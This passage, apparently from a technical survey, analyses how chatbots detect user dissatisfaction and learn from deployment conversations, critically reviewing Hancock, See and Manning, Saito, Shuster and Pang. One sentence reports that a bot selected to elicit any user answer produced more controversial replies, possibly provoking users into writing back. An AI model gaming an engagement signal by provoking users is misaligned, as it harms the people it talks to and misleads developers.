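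The user's next message was "you make no sense", and the conversation ended there. The classifier had treated the user's earlier complaint, "that has nothing to do with what i said", as a sign of satisfaction, so the system could store it as a human-bot example, with the complaint as the reply to imitate.

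## Dissatisfaction that users do not put into words

A self-feeding chatbot relies on users to show dissatisfaction in their next message. If a user dislikes a reply but carries on, the bot doesn't ask for feedback, and the system can store the user's message as a human-bot example. In the tests by Hancock and colleagues, users usually did show dissatisfaction when they rated a reply 1, since the classifier caught 84% of these replies. But these users were paid and had to grade every reply, and many of the replies were absurd.

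A bad reply doesn't always dissatisfy the user, and users who are dissatisfied don't always say so. Suppose a bot gives the wrong year for a battle. One user believes the answer and is satisfied. Another notices the mistake, is annoyed and looks the year up elsewhere. A classifier can detect dissatisfaction only if the user writes something like "that's wrong". Users may even prefer a made-up answer to a refusal, as participants did in the experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), although they were most satisfied with genuine answers.

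### Complaints to an Alexa chatbot

See and Manning studied the dissatisfaction that users expressed to Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford's entry in the Alexa Prize, a competition for voice chatbots. Between December 2019 and June 2020, Alexa customers in the United States could say "let's chat" to reach a randomly chosen chatbot from the competition. They were unpaid and could stop at any time. Half of the conversations with Chirpy lasted less than 2 minutes and 16 seconds.

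The study covers the part of Chirpy that composed its own replies, using a fairly small language model called GPT-2-medium. It chatted about food, family, feelings and plans. See and Manning collected 393,841 examples, each consisting of the conversation so far, one generated reply and the user's next message. They distinguished eight types of dissatisfaction and built a detector for each, plus one for dissatisfaction of any type:

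| What the user does | Example | Share of messages | Detector's AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for clarification | "what do you mean" | 2.28% | 0.616 |
| Says the bot misheard or ignored them | "that's not what i said" | 0.24% | 0.474 |
| Says the bot repeated itself | "you already said that" | 0.03% | 0.476 |
| Criticises the bot | "you're bad at this" | 0.56% | 0.647 |
| Objects to a personal question | "none of your business" | 0.11% | 0.504 |
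| Writes something offensive | Obscene remarks | 1.54% | 0.705 |
| Asks for another topic | "change the subject" | 0.59% | 0.492 |
| Ends the conversation | "i have to go bye bye" | 3.68% | 0.828 |
| Any of these | | 11.56% | 0.787 |

The detectors compare each new message with 3,240 messages that a member of the team had labelled by hand. A language model turns the new message $u$ into a vector, and the detector finds the $k$ labelled messages $u'_1,\dots,u'_k$ with the most similar vectors. The score for a type $D$ is the share of these neighbours that have the label:

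$$P(D\mid u)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_D(u'_j)$$

Here $\ell_D$ is 1 for a message of type $D$ and 0 otherwise. Seven neighbours worked best for dissatisfaction of any type. With that setting, a message with five dissatisfied neighbours scores 5/7, or 0.71. A message that matches one of the team's hand-written patterns scores 1 without any comparison.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A random detector's AUPRC equals the share of positive cases.

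The score of 0.787 is difficult to interpret because See and Manning chose the labelled messages to include more that showed dissatisfaction, taking some from conversations that users had rated 1 out of 5. They don't report what share of the labelled messages showed dissatisfaction, so it is unclear how far 0.787 is above chance. Precision would be lower on ordinary traffic, where about 11.6% of messages show dissatisfaction.

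The researchers also considered predicting sentiment instead of satisfaction but rejected it, partly because sentiment classifiers tend not to distinguish unhappiness with the conversation from unhappiness with something else.

### Most errors drew no complaint

To see how complaints relate to errors, See and Manning drew a random control sample of 100 turns. An annotator read each conversation up to the bot's reply, without seeing how the user reacted, and found at least one error in 53 of the replies. In 20 replies the bot ignored what the user had said, in 17 it referred to something nobody had mentioned or made a similar mistake, and in 15 it made a logical error.

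Users immediately expressed dissatisfaction after only eight of the 53 errors (15%). The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from 8% to 27%, but even the upper figure is low. A detector that recognised every complaint would have missed 45 of the 53 errors.

Some users helped the bot. One explained that cleaning a room means "you pick things up and put them away". Users were least tolerant of repetition, which made six of the eight types of dissatisfaction significantly more likely. Logical errors did not significantly increase any of them, and according to a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, users were particularly likely to carry on after such errors. A self-feeding chatbot with these users would therefore collect relatively few feedback examples about its faulty reasoning.

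The noisy setting explains some of the errors. In 22 of the 100 turns, the annotator couldn't tell what the user meant, often because speech recognition had garbled the words ("maybe go to cost coat"). In 12, the user was already dissatisfied. But the bot still made errors in 32 of the 69 turns with neither problem.

The 15% figure may overstate how often dissatisfied users keep quiet, because the annotator also counted errors that users might not mind. If a user says their mother is cool and the bot asks whether she is a nurse, this counts as a logical error, but it gives the user little reason to complain. A second annotator often disagreed about such cases. Their agreement was 0.45 on whether a reply contained any error and only 0.17 on logical errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the 45 users who said nothing were probably content. See and Manning compared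 errors with complaints, but they had no record of how users felt about individual replies.

### Complaints without an error

Users also expressed dissatisfaction when the bot had done nothing obviously wrong. Some replied to "What are you up to today?" by asking whether the bot was spying on them. Privacy objections were most common when the bot asked about feelings or living arrangements and least common when it asked about pets. Bot errors did not make privacy objections or offensive messages significantly more likely. The Stanford AI Lab estimates that more than 10% of conversations with Chirpy contained profanity or overtly offensive language, and some users may just have been testing the bot.

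Goodbyes were more likely after an error, but good conversations have to end too. Goodbyes are also the most common of the eight types. If a bot responds to "i have to go bye bye" by asking what it should have said, it is unlikely to learn anything useful.

A perfect complaint detector can therefore be a poor error detector. If 11.6% of the messages in the control sample expressed dissatisfaction, as in the full data, there were about 12 such messages. Eight followed an error, so about four followed a reply without one. A detector that flagged exactly these 12 messages would detect errors with a precision of about 0.67 (8/12), a recall of 0.15 (8/53) and an F1 of about 0.25.

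A complaint can also come late. In the 12 turns where the user was already dissatisfied, Chirpy's hand-written patterns had missed an earlier complaint. In See and Manning's regression, which holds the other problems constant, earlier dissatisfaction multiplied the odds of criticism by about 5.5 (a coefficient of 1.70, or $e^{1.70}$). The odds that the user would end the conversation were about four times as high, and the odds of an offensive message were about three and a half times as high. Users who were already dissatisfied were more likely to be offensive even after a good reply.

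See and Manning take this to mean that dissatisfaction escalates when the bot doesn't address it. Some people may also complain more than others, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, the latest reply may not be the main cause of the latest complaint.

This could lead a self-feeding chatbot to store feedback with the wrong context. In the 2019 conversation about the children's ages, the bot missed the user's first complaint, "that has nothing to do with what i said", and the user then wrote "you make no sense". Had the conversation continued, the bot would have asked what it should have said in response to the first complaint. It would have stored the answer as a reply to that complaint, although the user's real question was about the children.

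### ChatGPT users who marked the replies they disliked

To measure felt dissatisfaction, researchers have to ask users. In *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked people to look through their own ChatGPT conversations from the previous 30 days, submit ones that contained at least one dissatisfying reply, and mark those replies. Participants were paid for this, but they had already had the conversations for practical purposes, such as work or study. All the replies came from GPT-3.5.

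Participants often did not put their dissatisfaction into words. In about 34% of cases they made no further attempt to solve the problem, and some ended the conversation. The most common reaction, in 38% of cases, was to restate the request more precisely, for instance by adding instructions or asking for a shorter text. Users pointed out an error in only 11% of cases. People who said they knew little about language models were less likely to point out or correct errors, so feedback based on open complaints would come disproportionately from better-informed users.

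Saito and colleagues used the English part of these data to test whether a model can detect dissatisfaction in the user's next message. They had to remove 50 of the 157 conversations because the user had left straight after a dissatisfying reply. A self-feeding chatbot can't learn from these users, since they send no next message to classify and are no longer there to be asked for feedback.

That left 107 conversations with 824 user messages. Saito and colleagues labelled a message as dissatisfied if it came straight after a reply that the user had marked, which gave 147 dissatisfied messages (17.8%). Participants submitted only conversations that had gone wrong somewhere, so 17.8% isn't the normal rate for ChatGPT.

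The label describes how the user felt about the reply, so a dissatisfied user may write a message that a satisfied user could also have written. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a shop selling Apple Watches, disliked the result and wrote "SHORTER". Another was collecting unusual uses for a brick and asked for "10 more", was dissatisfied with those, and then asked for "5 more".

Saito and colleagues compared 12 detectors with four kinds of input. They trained two small versions of BERT, an older language model, and gave GPT-5.1 written instructions, with or without two examples. The other eight were anomaly detectors, which look for messages that differ from the rest. These are some of the results, as AUPRC averaged over five random splits of the data:

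| Detector | Bot's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | User's previous message and this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| Local outlier factor, OpenAI vectors | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |
| Random detector | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

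The best score in the study was 33.2%, about 15 percentage points above chance, so the messages contain some signal, but it is weak. BERT-small did almost as well with only the bot's reply as with only the user's message, and the difference was not statistically significant. This casts some doubt on the idea that dissatisfaction is much easier to see in the user's reaction.

GPT-5.1 did significantly better with the user's message than with the reply. Its scores were low partly because the instructions asked for a label of 0 or 1, while AUPRC also rewards detectors for ranking the messages within each label. By the usual formula, a yes-or-no detector that catches half of the dissatisfied messages and is right on 35% of the messages it flags has an AUPRC of about 26%, roughly what GPT-5.1 achieved.

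### Adding the bot's reply or the user's previous message

Adding the bot's reply reduced GPT-5.1's score from 25.9% to 19.9%, close to chance. Saito and colleagues think the model mistook changes of topic for dissatisfaction. In their example, ChatGPT explains how to program a search function, and the user replies with another line of code, "displaySearchResults(results)". GPT-5.1 wrongly classified the user as dissatisfied only when it was given both the reply and the message. The instructions may have encouraged this error, because they told the model to infer dissatisfaction even from messages that didn't state it.

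The explanation is plausible but rests on a single example. Dissatisfied users sometimes change the subject, but Kim and colleagues counted a switch to a different topic or task in only 1.4% of reactions. People using an assistant for work have many other reasons to change the subject, so a model that treats every change as a complaint will produce many false positives.

The user's previous message helped some of the anomaly detectors. The local outlier factor compares how densely other messages surround a message $x$ with how densely they surround its $k$ nearest neighbours, the set $N_k(x)$:

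$$\mathrm{LOF}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x'\in N_k(x)}\frac{\rho(x')}{\rho(x)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the local density. A message in a typical region scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher. With vectors from an OpenAI model, the method reached only 20.0% using the current message alone and 32.8% using the previous one as well. With vectors from BERT, adding the previous message improved the result by less than one point.

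Saito and colleagues suggest two reasons why the previous message helps detect dissatisfaction. A message like "SHORTER" contains little information by itself, and the previous message shows what the user was asking for. The user's style may also change when they become dissatisfied. The researchers compared 30 dissatisfied messages that were easier to detect with the previous message to 24 that scored high with or without it. Messages in the first group were shorter, averaging 10.4 words compared with 27.6. They also differed more in style from the user's previous message, with an average similarity of 0.74 compared with 0.93, where 1 means identical styles.

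These two explanations are hard to separate. The style measure averages over the words in a message, and an average over ten words varies more than an average over 28, so short messages may look like a change of style for purely statistical reasons. Both groups also consist entirely of dissatisfied messages. Showing that a change of style indicates dissatisfaction would require a comparison with satisfied messages.

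Looking for change can also miss users who repeat themselves. The anomaly detectors gave "5 more" a low score because it was similar to "10 more". In Polish, Spanish and Japanese, adding the previous message did not consistently improve results, but these datasets were tiny, with only six dissatisfied messages in the Spanish one.

### Why the signal is weaker than in 2019

An AUPRC of 33% looks terrible next to the F1 scores of 0.84 to 0.90 in the 2019 tests, but the numbers measure different things:

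| | 2019 small-talk bot | Chirpy Cardinal | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Paid workers | Unpaid Alexa customers | People using ChatGPT for practical tasks |
| Source of the label | The user's rating during the chat | An annotator's reading of the message | The user's mark on the reply, up to 30 days later |
| Positive cases in the test | About 38% | Not reported | 17.8% |
| Best result for dissatisfaction in general | F1 of 0.90 | AUPRC of 0.787 | AUPRC of 0.332 |
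| No-information score | F1 of 0.55 | Not known | AUPRC of 0.178 |

F1 measures performance at one threshold, while AUPRC covers all thresholds, and both fall when positive cases are rarer. A rough calculation can correct for the differences in metric and in the share of bad replies. If only 17.8% of replies were bad and its error rates stayed the same, the 2019 classifier with 1,000 training examples would have a precision of about 0.65 and an F1 of about 0.73. Its AUPRC would be at least about 0.57, even if its scores showed only whether each message was above or below the threshold. This is still far above 0.33, so the two differences explain only part of the gap.

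The two AUPRC scores aren't comparable either. See and Manning's annotator labelled a message as dissatisfied based on what it said, so the evidence was always in the text. Saito and colleagues labelled messages by how the user felt, and no detector can identify from the text a feeling the user didn't express in it.

Whether users complain probably depends on the type of mistake. The 2019 bot answered a question about Christmas by talking about cakes, and almost anyone would react to that. The ChatGPT users mostly disliked replies that misunderstood what they wanted, were too general or had the wrong format or tone, and a new request is a natural response to those. But absurd replies don't always draw complaints, since Chirpy made errors in about half of its replies and most users carried on. No study gave the same users both a weak bot and a strong one, so the effect of better replies can't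 be separated from differences between users.

See and Manning describe their users as generally polite. The ChatGPT users may have been busy or thought complaining would achieve nothing. None of the data distinguish between these reasons for not complaining.

Self-reported labels can't be the whole explanation, because the 2019 ratings were self-reported too. The two sets of labels also differ in when users gave them and how strong the dissatisfaction had to be. The 2019 workers rated each reply while writing their next message, and only the worst rating counted as dissatisfied. The ChatGPT users marked replies afterwards and could include ones that had bothered them only "a little". They may also have left some bad replies unmarked. In Japanese data that Saito and colleagues collected in the same way, one user told ChatGPT it was wrong and corrected it but did not mark the reply as dissatisfying.

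The small dataset must have hurt the trained detectors. Each had about 490 training messages, fewer than 90 of them from dissatisfied users, and a larger BERT-type model failed to learn anything useful. GPT-5.1 needed no training and still did badly, which suggests that dissatisfaction is also hard to detect from the messages themselves, although this evidence is weaker because GPT-5.1 gave yes-or-no answers.

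A fairly simple experiment would separate some of these explanations. Outside readers could mark which of the 147 dissatisfied messages express dissatisfaction. If they marked most of them, better detectors should be able to do the same. If they marked only a few, most of the users had not put their dissatisfaction into words.

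## Learning from the user's messages and from the bot's own replies

When a user dislikes a reply but carries on politely, storing the user's message as a human-bot example does less harm than one might expect, because the model learns to imitate that message, not the disliked reply.

Suppose the last three messages are $h_1$ from the user, $b$ from the bot and $h_2$ from the user. If the satisfaction score is above the threshold, the system stores this example:

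$$x=(h_1,b),\qquad y=h_2$$

In the next round of training, the model learns to produce the user's replies to the bot's own messages.

One of the deployment conversations that Hancock and colleagues print shows why the user's side is safer to copy. The user asks whether the bot likes dogs and mentions a new puppy. The bot says that it loves planting things outside and asks "how about you?" The user answers "that is nice i love to plant too!", and the bot carries on without asking for feedback. A system could make two training examples out of this exchange:

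| The context ends with | Reply to imitate | What the model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| The bot's line about planting | The user's message about planting | To respond to what the other person just said |
| The user's question about dogs | The bot's line about planting | To answer a question about dogs by talking about plants |

A self-feeding chatbot stores only the user's messages as replies to learn from. Any mistake by the bot appears only in the context, and the user's message is a sensible answer to it. Such examples are also plentiful, and the first deployed bot collected about two of them for every feedback example.

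### Both speakers need the same role

Imitating the user works only if the bot is supposed to talk like a user. This is the case in small talk, where both speakers ask questions, answer them and talk about their lives. In customer service the speakers have different roles, and a bot that learned to imitate customers would write messages like "My parcel hasn't arrived" instead of helping to find the parcel. Hancock and colleagues were unsure whether human-bot examples would be useful in such a setting. Feedback examples would still be useful, because they concern what the bot should have said.

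*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) uses the same method with different roles. The researchers took conversations between people and role-playing chatbots and trained a language model to produce the user's messages, given the character's messages as input. They also trained it to end the session where the user had. They use the resulting simulated user to evaluate role-playing chatbots.

Small talk can be lopsided too. The Alexa chatbot Chirpy Cardinal nearly always asked a question, because its developers selected generated replies that contained one. Its users therefore spent much of their time answering, and a bot that imitated them would probably ask far fewer questions. See and Manning class the Alexa Prize as an asymmetric setting for this kind of learning.

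### Leaving out the complaints

The system also uses the satisfaction classifier as a filter and doesn't store messages that the classifier marks as dissatisfied. When Hancock and colleagues included these messages among the 60,000 human-bot examples, hits@1/20 fell by 1.2 points for the model trained on 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 points for the model trained on 131,000.

With the smaller dataset, the filtered examples raised accuracy by 5.1 points, and the filter accounts for less than a quarter of that gain. With the larger dataset, the filtered examples raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so without the filter the model would have done slightly worse than with no human-bot examples at all. However, a difference of 0.3 points is small compared with the variation between training runs.

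Hancock and colleagues left the complaints out because they aren't typical of normal conversation. The harm must come from the complaints making the model worse at scoring ordinary replies. The bot can't repeat a stored complaint such as "you make no sense", because it chooses its replies only from human-human conversations, both in the test and in live use. A chatbot that composes its own sentences could also learn to complain.

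At the error rates of the classifier trained on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of the messages that pass the filter still follow a reply that the user would have rated 1. Many of these are probably harmless, since messages that the classifier mistakes for normal conversation often read like normal conversation.

### Collecting messages from the players of a game

The human-bot examples of 2019 came from paid workers. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) collected messages from people talking to a bot for fun. They released a free text-based game set in a medieval fantasy world and advertised it online. The player and a retrieval chatbot each play a character, such as a goat and a mountain lion on a sea cliff, and write six messages each. A model awards stars for how well each of the player's messages fits the context. The player can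 then start another conversation or stop.

The player and the bot both play characters, so their roles match. The researchers used every player message as a training target, without using a satisfaction classifier or asking for feedback. They assumed that an engaged player writes good messages even when the bot makes mistakes.

By the time they froze the data, 13,188 players had written 230,992 messages in 41,131 conversations. The researchers trained the model three times, deploying the first two versions to collect more messages. These are the hits@1/20 scores:

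| Training data | Conversations from the game | Crowdsourced conversations | Crowdsourced, new locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 111,000 crowdsourced messages | 81.61% | 87.12% | 82.43% |
| The same plus 50,982 player messages | 84.60% | 87.65% | 82.70% |
| The same plus 230,992 player messages | 87.63% | 87.72% | 83.48% |

The scores are much higher than in 2019, but the model was far larger, had already been trained on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, and was given the characters and the location.

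Accuracy rose by 6 points on conversations from the game and by about 1 point or less on the crowdsourced ones, so much of the improvement seems to be specific to how players talk. Players used "stab" 8.5 times as often as crowdworkers did, "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "ur" 93 times as often. Learning this language is useful to a bot that has to talk to these players, and such adaptation is the main attraction of learning after deployment, but it also leads the bot to take on its users' habits.

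A model that predicts players' messages well may not be fun to talk to, so Shuster and colleagues also assigned different models to conversations at random and recorded how often players went on to another conversation. Depending on the model, 68 to 75% did. Adding the first 50,982 player messages to the training data raised this rate by 1.3 points, with a reported uncertainty of ±0.7. Shuster and colleagues don't specify whether that is a standard error or a confidence interval. If it is a standard error, the gain could plausibly be due to chance.

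Two changes to the model helped more. Training it not to repeat earlier messages added 2.6 points, and controlling the specificity of its replies added 2.5. A larger model made fewer mistakes but lowered the rate by 3.2 points. In a separate test, crowdworkers marked the larger model's messages as repetitive or boring more than twice as often as the smaller model's.

Advertising the game cost about a fifth as much per message as crowdsourcing would have. This figure seems to include the bot's messages, which make up half of the total, so each player message probably cost about two fifths as much as a crowdsourced one. Player messages were also more useful for predicting what players say. Training on them gave an accuracy of 83.59% on the game's validation set, compared with 80.63% for the same number of crowdsourced messages.

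Filtering did not help here. Dropping the conversations with the fewest stars reduced accuracy from 87.06% to 86.69%, and a stricter cut-off reduced it to 85.38%, even though the validation set contained only conversations with at least nine stars. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, because the stars measure how predictable a player's messages are, and a low score may mean an unusual message rather than a complaint. Nobody tested a satisfaction classifier on the game data.

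### Imitating the bot's own replies

A bot's log contains about as many messages from the bot as from the user, and Hancock and colleagues tried using these as training targets too. They compared a set of unfiltered bot replies with a set of replies whose predicted satisfaction was above 0.5. Both made the model worse:

| Human-human examples | No bot replies | 33,000 unfiltered replies | 32,000 filtered replies |
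|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.3% | 19.3% | 22.7% |
| 131,000 | 44.7% | 39.0% | 40.4% |

The filter recovered 3.4 points in the first row and 1.4 in the second, more than it added for the user's messages. But learning from the replies that users seemed to like still lowered the scores by 7.6 and 4.3 points.

The loss is smaller in the second row, presumably because the bot's replies made up only a fifth of the training data, versus over 60% in the first. The model in the second row was also learning from a weaker model, since the deployed bots had trained on only 20,000 human-human examples. Learning from a weaker model can't explain the loss in the first row, where the model scored well below the bot it was imitating.

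A more likely reason is that the live bot picks each reply from 127,712 candidates, which is much harder than picking from 20. When Hancock and colleagues used 10,000 candidates in the test, the model with 20,000 examples ranked the true reply first only 0.8% of the time. Many of its other choices may have been acceptable, but plenty must have been like the line about planting, which didn't fit the question but didn't bother the user.

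The game data gave a similar result. Shuster and colleagues found that a model trained on the players' messages had an accuracy of 86.05% on the game's validation set, compared with 73.96% for one trained on the bot's messages. In the published version, *Dialogue in the Wild* (2021), they repeated the comparison with a model that composes its replies. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between at each word, was 12.05 after training on the players' messages and 15.15 after training on the bot's. Lower perplexity is better.

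The researchers also trained on the players' and the bot's messages together, with a marker showing whether a person or a model had written each one. Perplexity was then 12.10 on the game's validation set, almost the same as with the players' messages alone, and it improved slightly on crowdsourced conversations, from 13.71 to 13.60. The marker largely prevents the harm from training on the bot's messages, but those messages still add very little.

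Shi and colleagues had better conditions for this kind of learning, with a much stronger chatbot and a classifier that was about 95% accurate on their data. They started with a model trained on corrections written by people, then added the bot's replies that the classifier judged to be good. Adding these replies made little difference. Word overlap with human-written replies fell from 16.2 to 15.7 on the validation set, rose from 15.6 to 15.8 on the test set, and stayed at 17.9 on new topics. That makes sense, since the bot can't learn much from replies it already gives.

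The 2019 system used a retrieval model and trained it on the users' messages. The experiment with the bot's own replies failed. See and Manning later wrote, mistakenly, that the system used satisfaction to find high-quality bot utterances and trained a generative model on them.

### Why very good replies are hard to recognise

Training only on the bot's very good replies might have worked, but Hancock and colleagues judged that the classifier for identifying them, with a precision of 0.70 at 10% recall, was not accurate enough to improve the bot.

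The ratings in the paper's appendix help illustrate this. If we leave out the 4s, as the researchers did, 14 of the remaining 31 replies are rated 5, so picking replies at random would have a precision of 0.45. At that rate, about 450 of every 1,000 replies would be very good. At 10% recall, the classifier would find 45 of these and also pick about 19 that users had rated 3 or lower.

The deployment conversations show why complaints are easier to detect. Users wrote "what are you talking about" after the bot claimed to be 15, after it mentioned somebody who watches it draw, and after it commiserated with a user who was having a good day. A classifier can learn to detect all three complaints from this phrase alone. Messages that follow very good replies, such as "jazz is a fun genre. i play the trombone" and "wow awesome, i live in canada", have almost nothing in common except that they continue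 the conversation.

The labels also made the task harder. The negative class included replies rated 2 and 3, which users often answer in a friendly way. A detector that rejected only the replies in the appendix that drew one of the 11 complaints with a rating of 1 would accept 20 of the 31 replies, including all 14 rated 5, for a precision of 0.70. This matches the published figure exactly, which is partly luck with so few replies. But it suggests that the classifier for very good replies may have learned little beyond recognising complaints.

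### Choosing between replies before sending one

The user's reaction can also help the bot choose its replies without making it imitate them. See and Manning trained a model to predict, from the context $c$ and a possible reply $b$, how likely the user's next message was to express dissatisfaction. The training targets came from their automatic detector, applied to the messages that users had actually sent. For a new context, the chatbot generates 20 candidates, and the predictor selects the one with the lowest risk:

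$$b^*=\arg\min_{b\,\in\,\{b_1,\dots,b_{20}\}} P(\text{dissatisfied}\mid c,b)$$

A test of this used 270 contexts in which the user's last message was clear and the user was not already dissatisfied. One evaluator compared the reply selected by the predictor with a random one from the other 19, without knowing which was which. The evaluator preferred the selected reply in 46.3% of cases and the random reply in 35.6%, and had no preference in the rest.

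The difference is modest, and the reported p-value of 0.03 overstates the evidence for it. The percentages correspond to 125 wins and 96 losses, for which a one-sided test gives 0.03. A two-sided test, which also allows for the predictor being worse than chance, gives about 0.06. A random reply is also a weak baseline. See and Manning did not compare the predictor with the deployed chatbot's usual rule, which was to send the longest suitable candidate that contained a question.

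The result is still surprising, because the predictor's scores seemed to be unrelated to the bot's errors. In the control sample of 100 turns, the correlation between the two was 0.022 (p = 0.83). The scores correlated more strongly with whether the user was already dissatisfied (0.26).

Both results can be true because they involve different comparisons. Suppose the predictor assigns a risk of 0.50 to a good reply and 0.60 to a faulty one when the user is already annoyed, but 0.05 and 0.15 when the user is enjoying the chat. It picks the good reply for both users, yet it scores the faulty reply to the happy user (0.15) much lower than the good reply to the annoyed one (0.50). In a sample that mixes many conversations, these differences between users can hide the relationship between scores and errors. They cancel out when all 20 candidates answer the same message from the same user.

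See and Manning suggest this explanation, and their other results fit it. The predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.30 with the detector's labels. A version given only the context reached 0.25, and one given only the reply reached 0.23, so replies carry some information too. Part of that information is the type of question, since "What happened?" tends to precede dissatisfaction and "Did you have fun?" doesn't. The control sample of 100 turns is also too small to rule out a weak correlation with errors, because it is compatible with any value from about −0.2 to 0.2.

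Choosing between candidate replies is less demanding than collecting replies to imitate, because the chosen one only has to be better than the alternatives and need not be good in itself.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, used the same approach with 3.1 million replies from Meta's BlenderBot and as many messages from its users. Their classifiers predicted simple properties of the user's next message, such as its length, and selected the best of 20 candidates. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the normal bot's, and a language model checked both for unwanted content. These are some of the results, with the lead calculated as the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost:

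| What the classifier predicts | Lead over the normal bot | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal bot, no classifier | | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The answer has at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The answer is joyful and has at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Both positive leads in the table are statistically significant. They are similar in size to See and Manning's 10.7 points, but were measured against the normal bot rather than a random candidate. But the choice of signal matters a great deal. Selecting for joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies, while selecting for any answer at all increased it by nearly half and didn't make the replies better. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into writing back.

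## Asking a dissatisfied user what the bot should have said

A user's messages show a self-feeding chatbot how people carry on a conversation, but not what it should have said when it answered badly, so it has to ask the user.

In one deployment conversation that Hancock and colleagues print, the user asks what the bot's favourite drink is. The bot says it loves animals and works at the zoo, and the user writes "wrong answer". The bot apologises and asks what it could have said, and the user suggests juice, coke or wine. The bot thanks the user, promises to try to remember that, and asks for a new topic, and the user asks whether the bot is religious.

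The system also resets the bot's history, but this can hardly affect more than the next reply, because the model reads only the last two messages. The change of topic matters more to the user, who asked about drinks, explained how to answer and still didn't get an answer. The bot also doesn't remember anything in the ordinary sense, because the feedback has no effect until the developers retrain the model.

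### Two wordings of the question

In the conversations where workers rated each reply, the bot asked "what should i have said instead?" By the last batch of deployment conversations, it asked "whether i messed up or not, what could i have said" and then quoted the message it had failed to answer.

The early wording implies that the bot made a mistake. That was safe during the rating phase, when the bot seems to have asked only after a rating of 1. In deployment, a classifier decides when to ask, and in the test it was wrong about one in six times that it flagged dissatisfaction. A satisfied user has no good answer to "what should I have said instead?" and might write "nothing, that was fine", which the system would store as a feedback example. With the later wording, the same user can offer another suitable reply, and the example is still usable.

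Quoting the earlier message probably helps too, because the user has since read an irrelevant reply and complained about it, and may not know which message the bot is asking about. The quoted message is also the last message in the context that the system will pair with the user's answer.

The paper reports no comparison of the two wordings, so it is unknown whether the later one produced better answers. The bot asked the same question after every kind of mistake, but Hancock and colleagues suggest that a future bot could learn which question gets the most useful feedback in a given context.

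### What the system cuts from the context

The log of a feedback request contains the user's original message $h_1$, the bad reply $b$, the complaint $h_2$, the request $q$ and the user's answer $f$. The system stores only the beginning and the end:

$$h_1,\;b,\;h_2,\;q,\;f \quad\longrightarrow\quad x=(\dots,h_1),\qquad y=f$$

According to ParlAI, the researchers removed the three messages between the user's question and the suggested answer so that the context would look mostly like normal conversation. The bot needs to learn what to say after a question about drinks, and in live use no apology will follow that question. Removing the messages matters even more because the history is short. If they stayed in, the last two messages before the answer would be "wrong answer" and the bot's own request, and the model would mostly learn how people respond to apologies.

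The cut also places the correction directly after the question. This avoids a problem Weston found in 2016, when forward prediction did badly on stories where a request for help came between the two.

The disadvantage is that the model, unlike Weston's, isn't given the mistaken reply the user is commenting on. Usually this does little harm, because feedback like "my favorite food is pizza" makes sense without the reply it was meant to replace. But the user who asked about art and got a question about pets answered the feedback request with "we weren't talking about pets". The stored context ends with the question about art, and nothing in it could help a model predict an answer about pets.

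### Four kinds of answer

Hancock and colleagues sorted a random sample of 200 answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim reply | 53.0% | "no, i have never been to kansas" |
| Suggestion | 24.5% | "you could say hey, i'm 30. how old are you?" |
| Instructions | 14.5% | "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" |
| Options | 8.0% | "you should have said new york, texas or maryland" |

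Only the verbatim replies would work unchanged in a conversation. A suggestion contains a usable reply with extra words around it. An instruction can make the conversation worse if the bot repeats it. For example, a bot that responds to a question about breakfast with "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is" has asked the user the same question instead of answering it.

The variety arises partly because the conversations are small talk. In Weston's experiments the teacher knew the correct answer, such as where Mary was, but nobody knows the favourite drink of a chatbot with no profile. Users therefore have to invent a fact about the bot, list several possibilities or describe the sort of answer they wanted. The user who asked whether the bot was religious wrote two complete answers, one for a bot that goes to church every week and one for a bot that has never been.

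Sreedhar, Ni and Reddy (2020), in *Learning Improvised Chatbots from Adversarial Modifications of Natural Language Feedback*, reused these data to train a model that turns feedback into normal replies. In their random sample of 200 answers, the model copied or paraphrased 41.5%, trimmed 40% and rewrote 18.5%. The model's choices weren't always right, but they suggest that about half of the answers need some editing.

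The answers in the paper's printed deployment conversations are less like normal replies. Only one of the 12 is clearly something the bot could have said word for word, "that would be very cute", to a user who wants a picture of their animals with Santa. Three others mostly restate what the user had been asking about: "we were talking about music", "i was talking about your gender" and "i was asking about school or education". The answer about pets only says what the subject wasn't. Two of the three restatements and the answer about pets come from the same worker, so these conversations are a poor guide to how common such answers are.

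None of the four kinds fits well with an answer that only names the subject. The percentages add up to 100, so the researchers must have counted any such answers under one of the four. Shi and colleagues later drew a distinction that is useful here: a comment such as "You are talking nonsense!" helps a classifier recognise a bad reply but hardly helps anyone write a better one.

### Learning to predict the answer

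Hancock and colleagues trained on all of these answers without cleaning them. They could do this because the model learns to predict the feedback rather than say it. Predicting feedback is an auxiliary task, a second task that developers add because practising it should improve the main one.

The training works in the same way as for replies and uses the same two networks, $u$ and $v$. In a batch of $n$ examples, the model has to match each context $x_i$ with the answer $f_i$ that the user gave:

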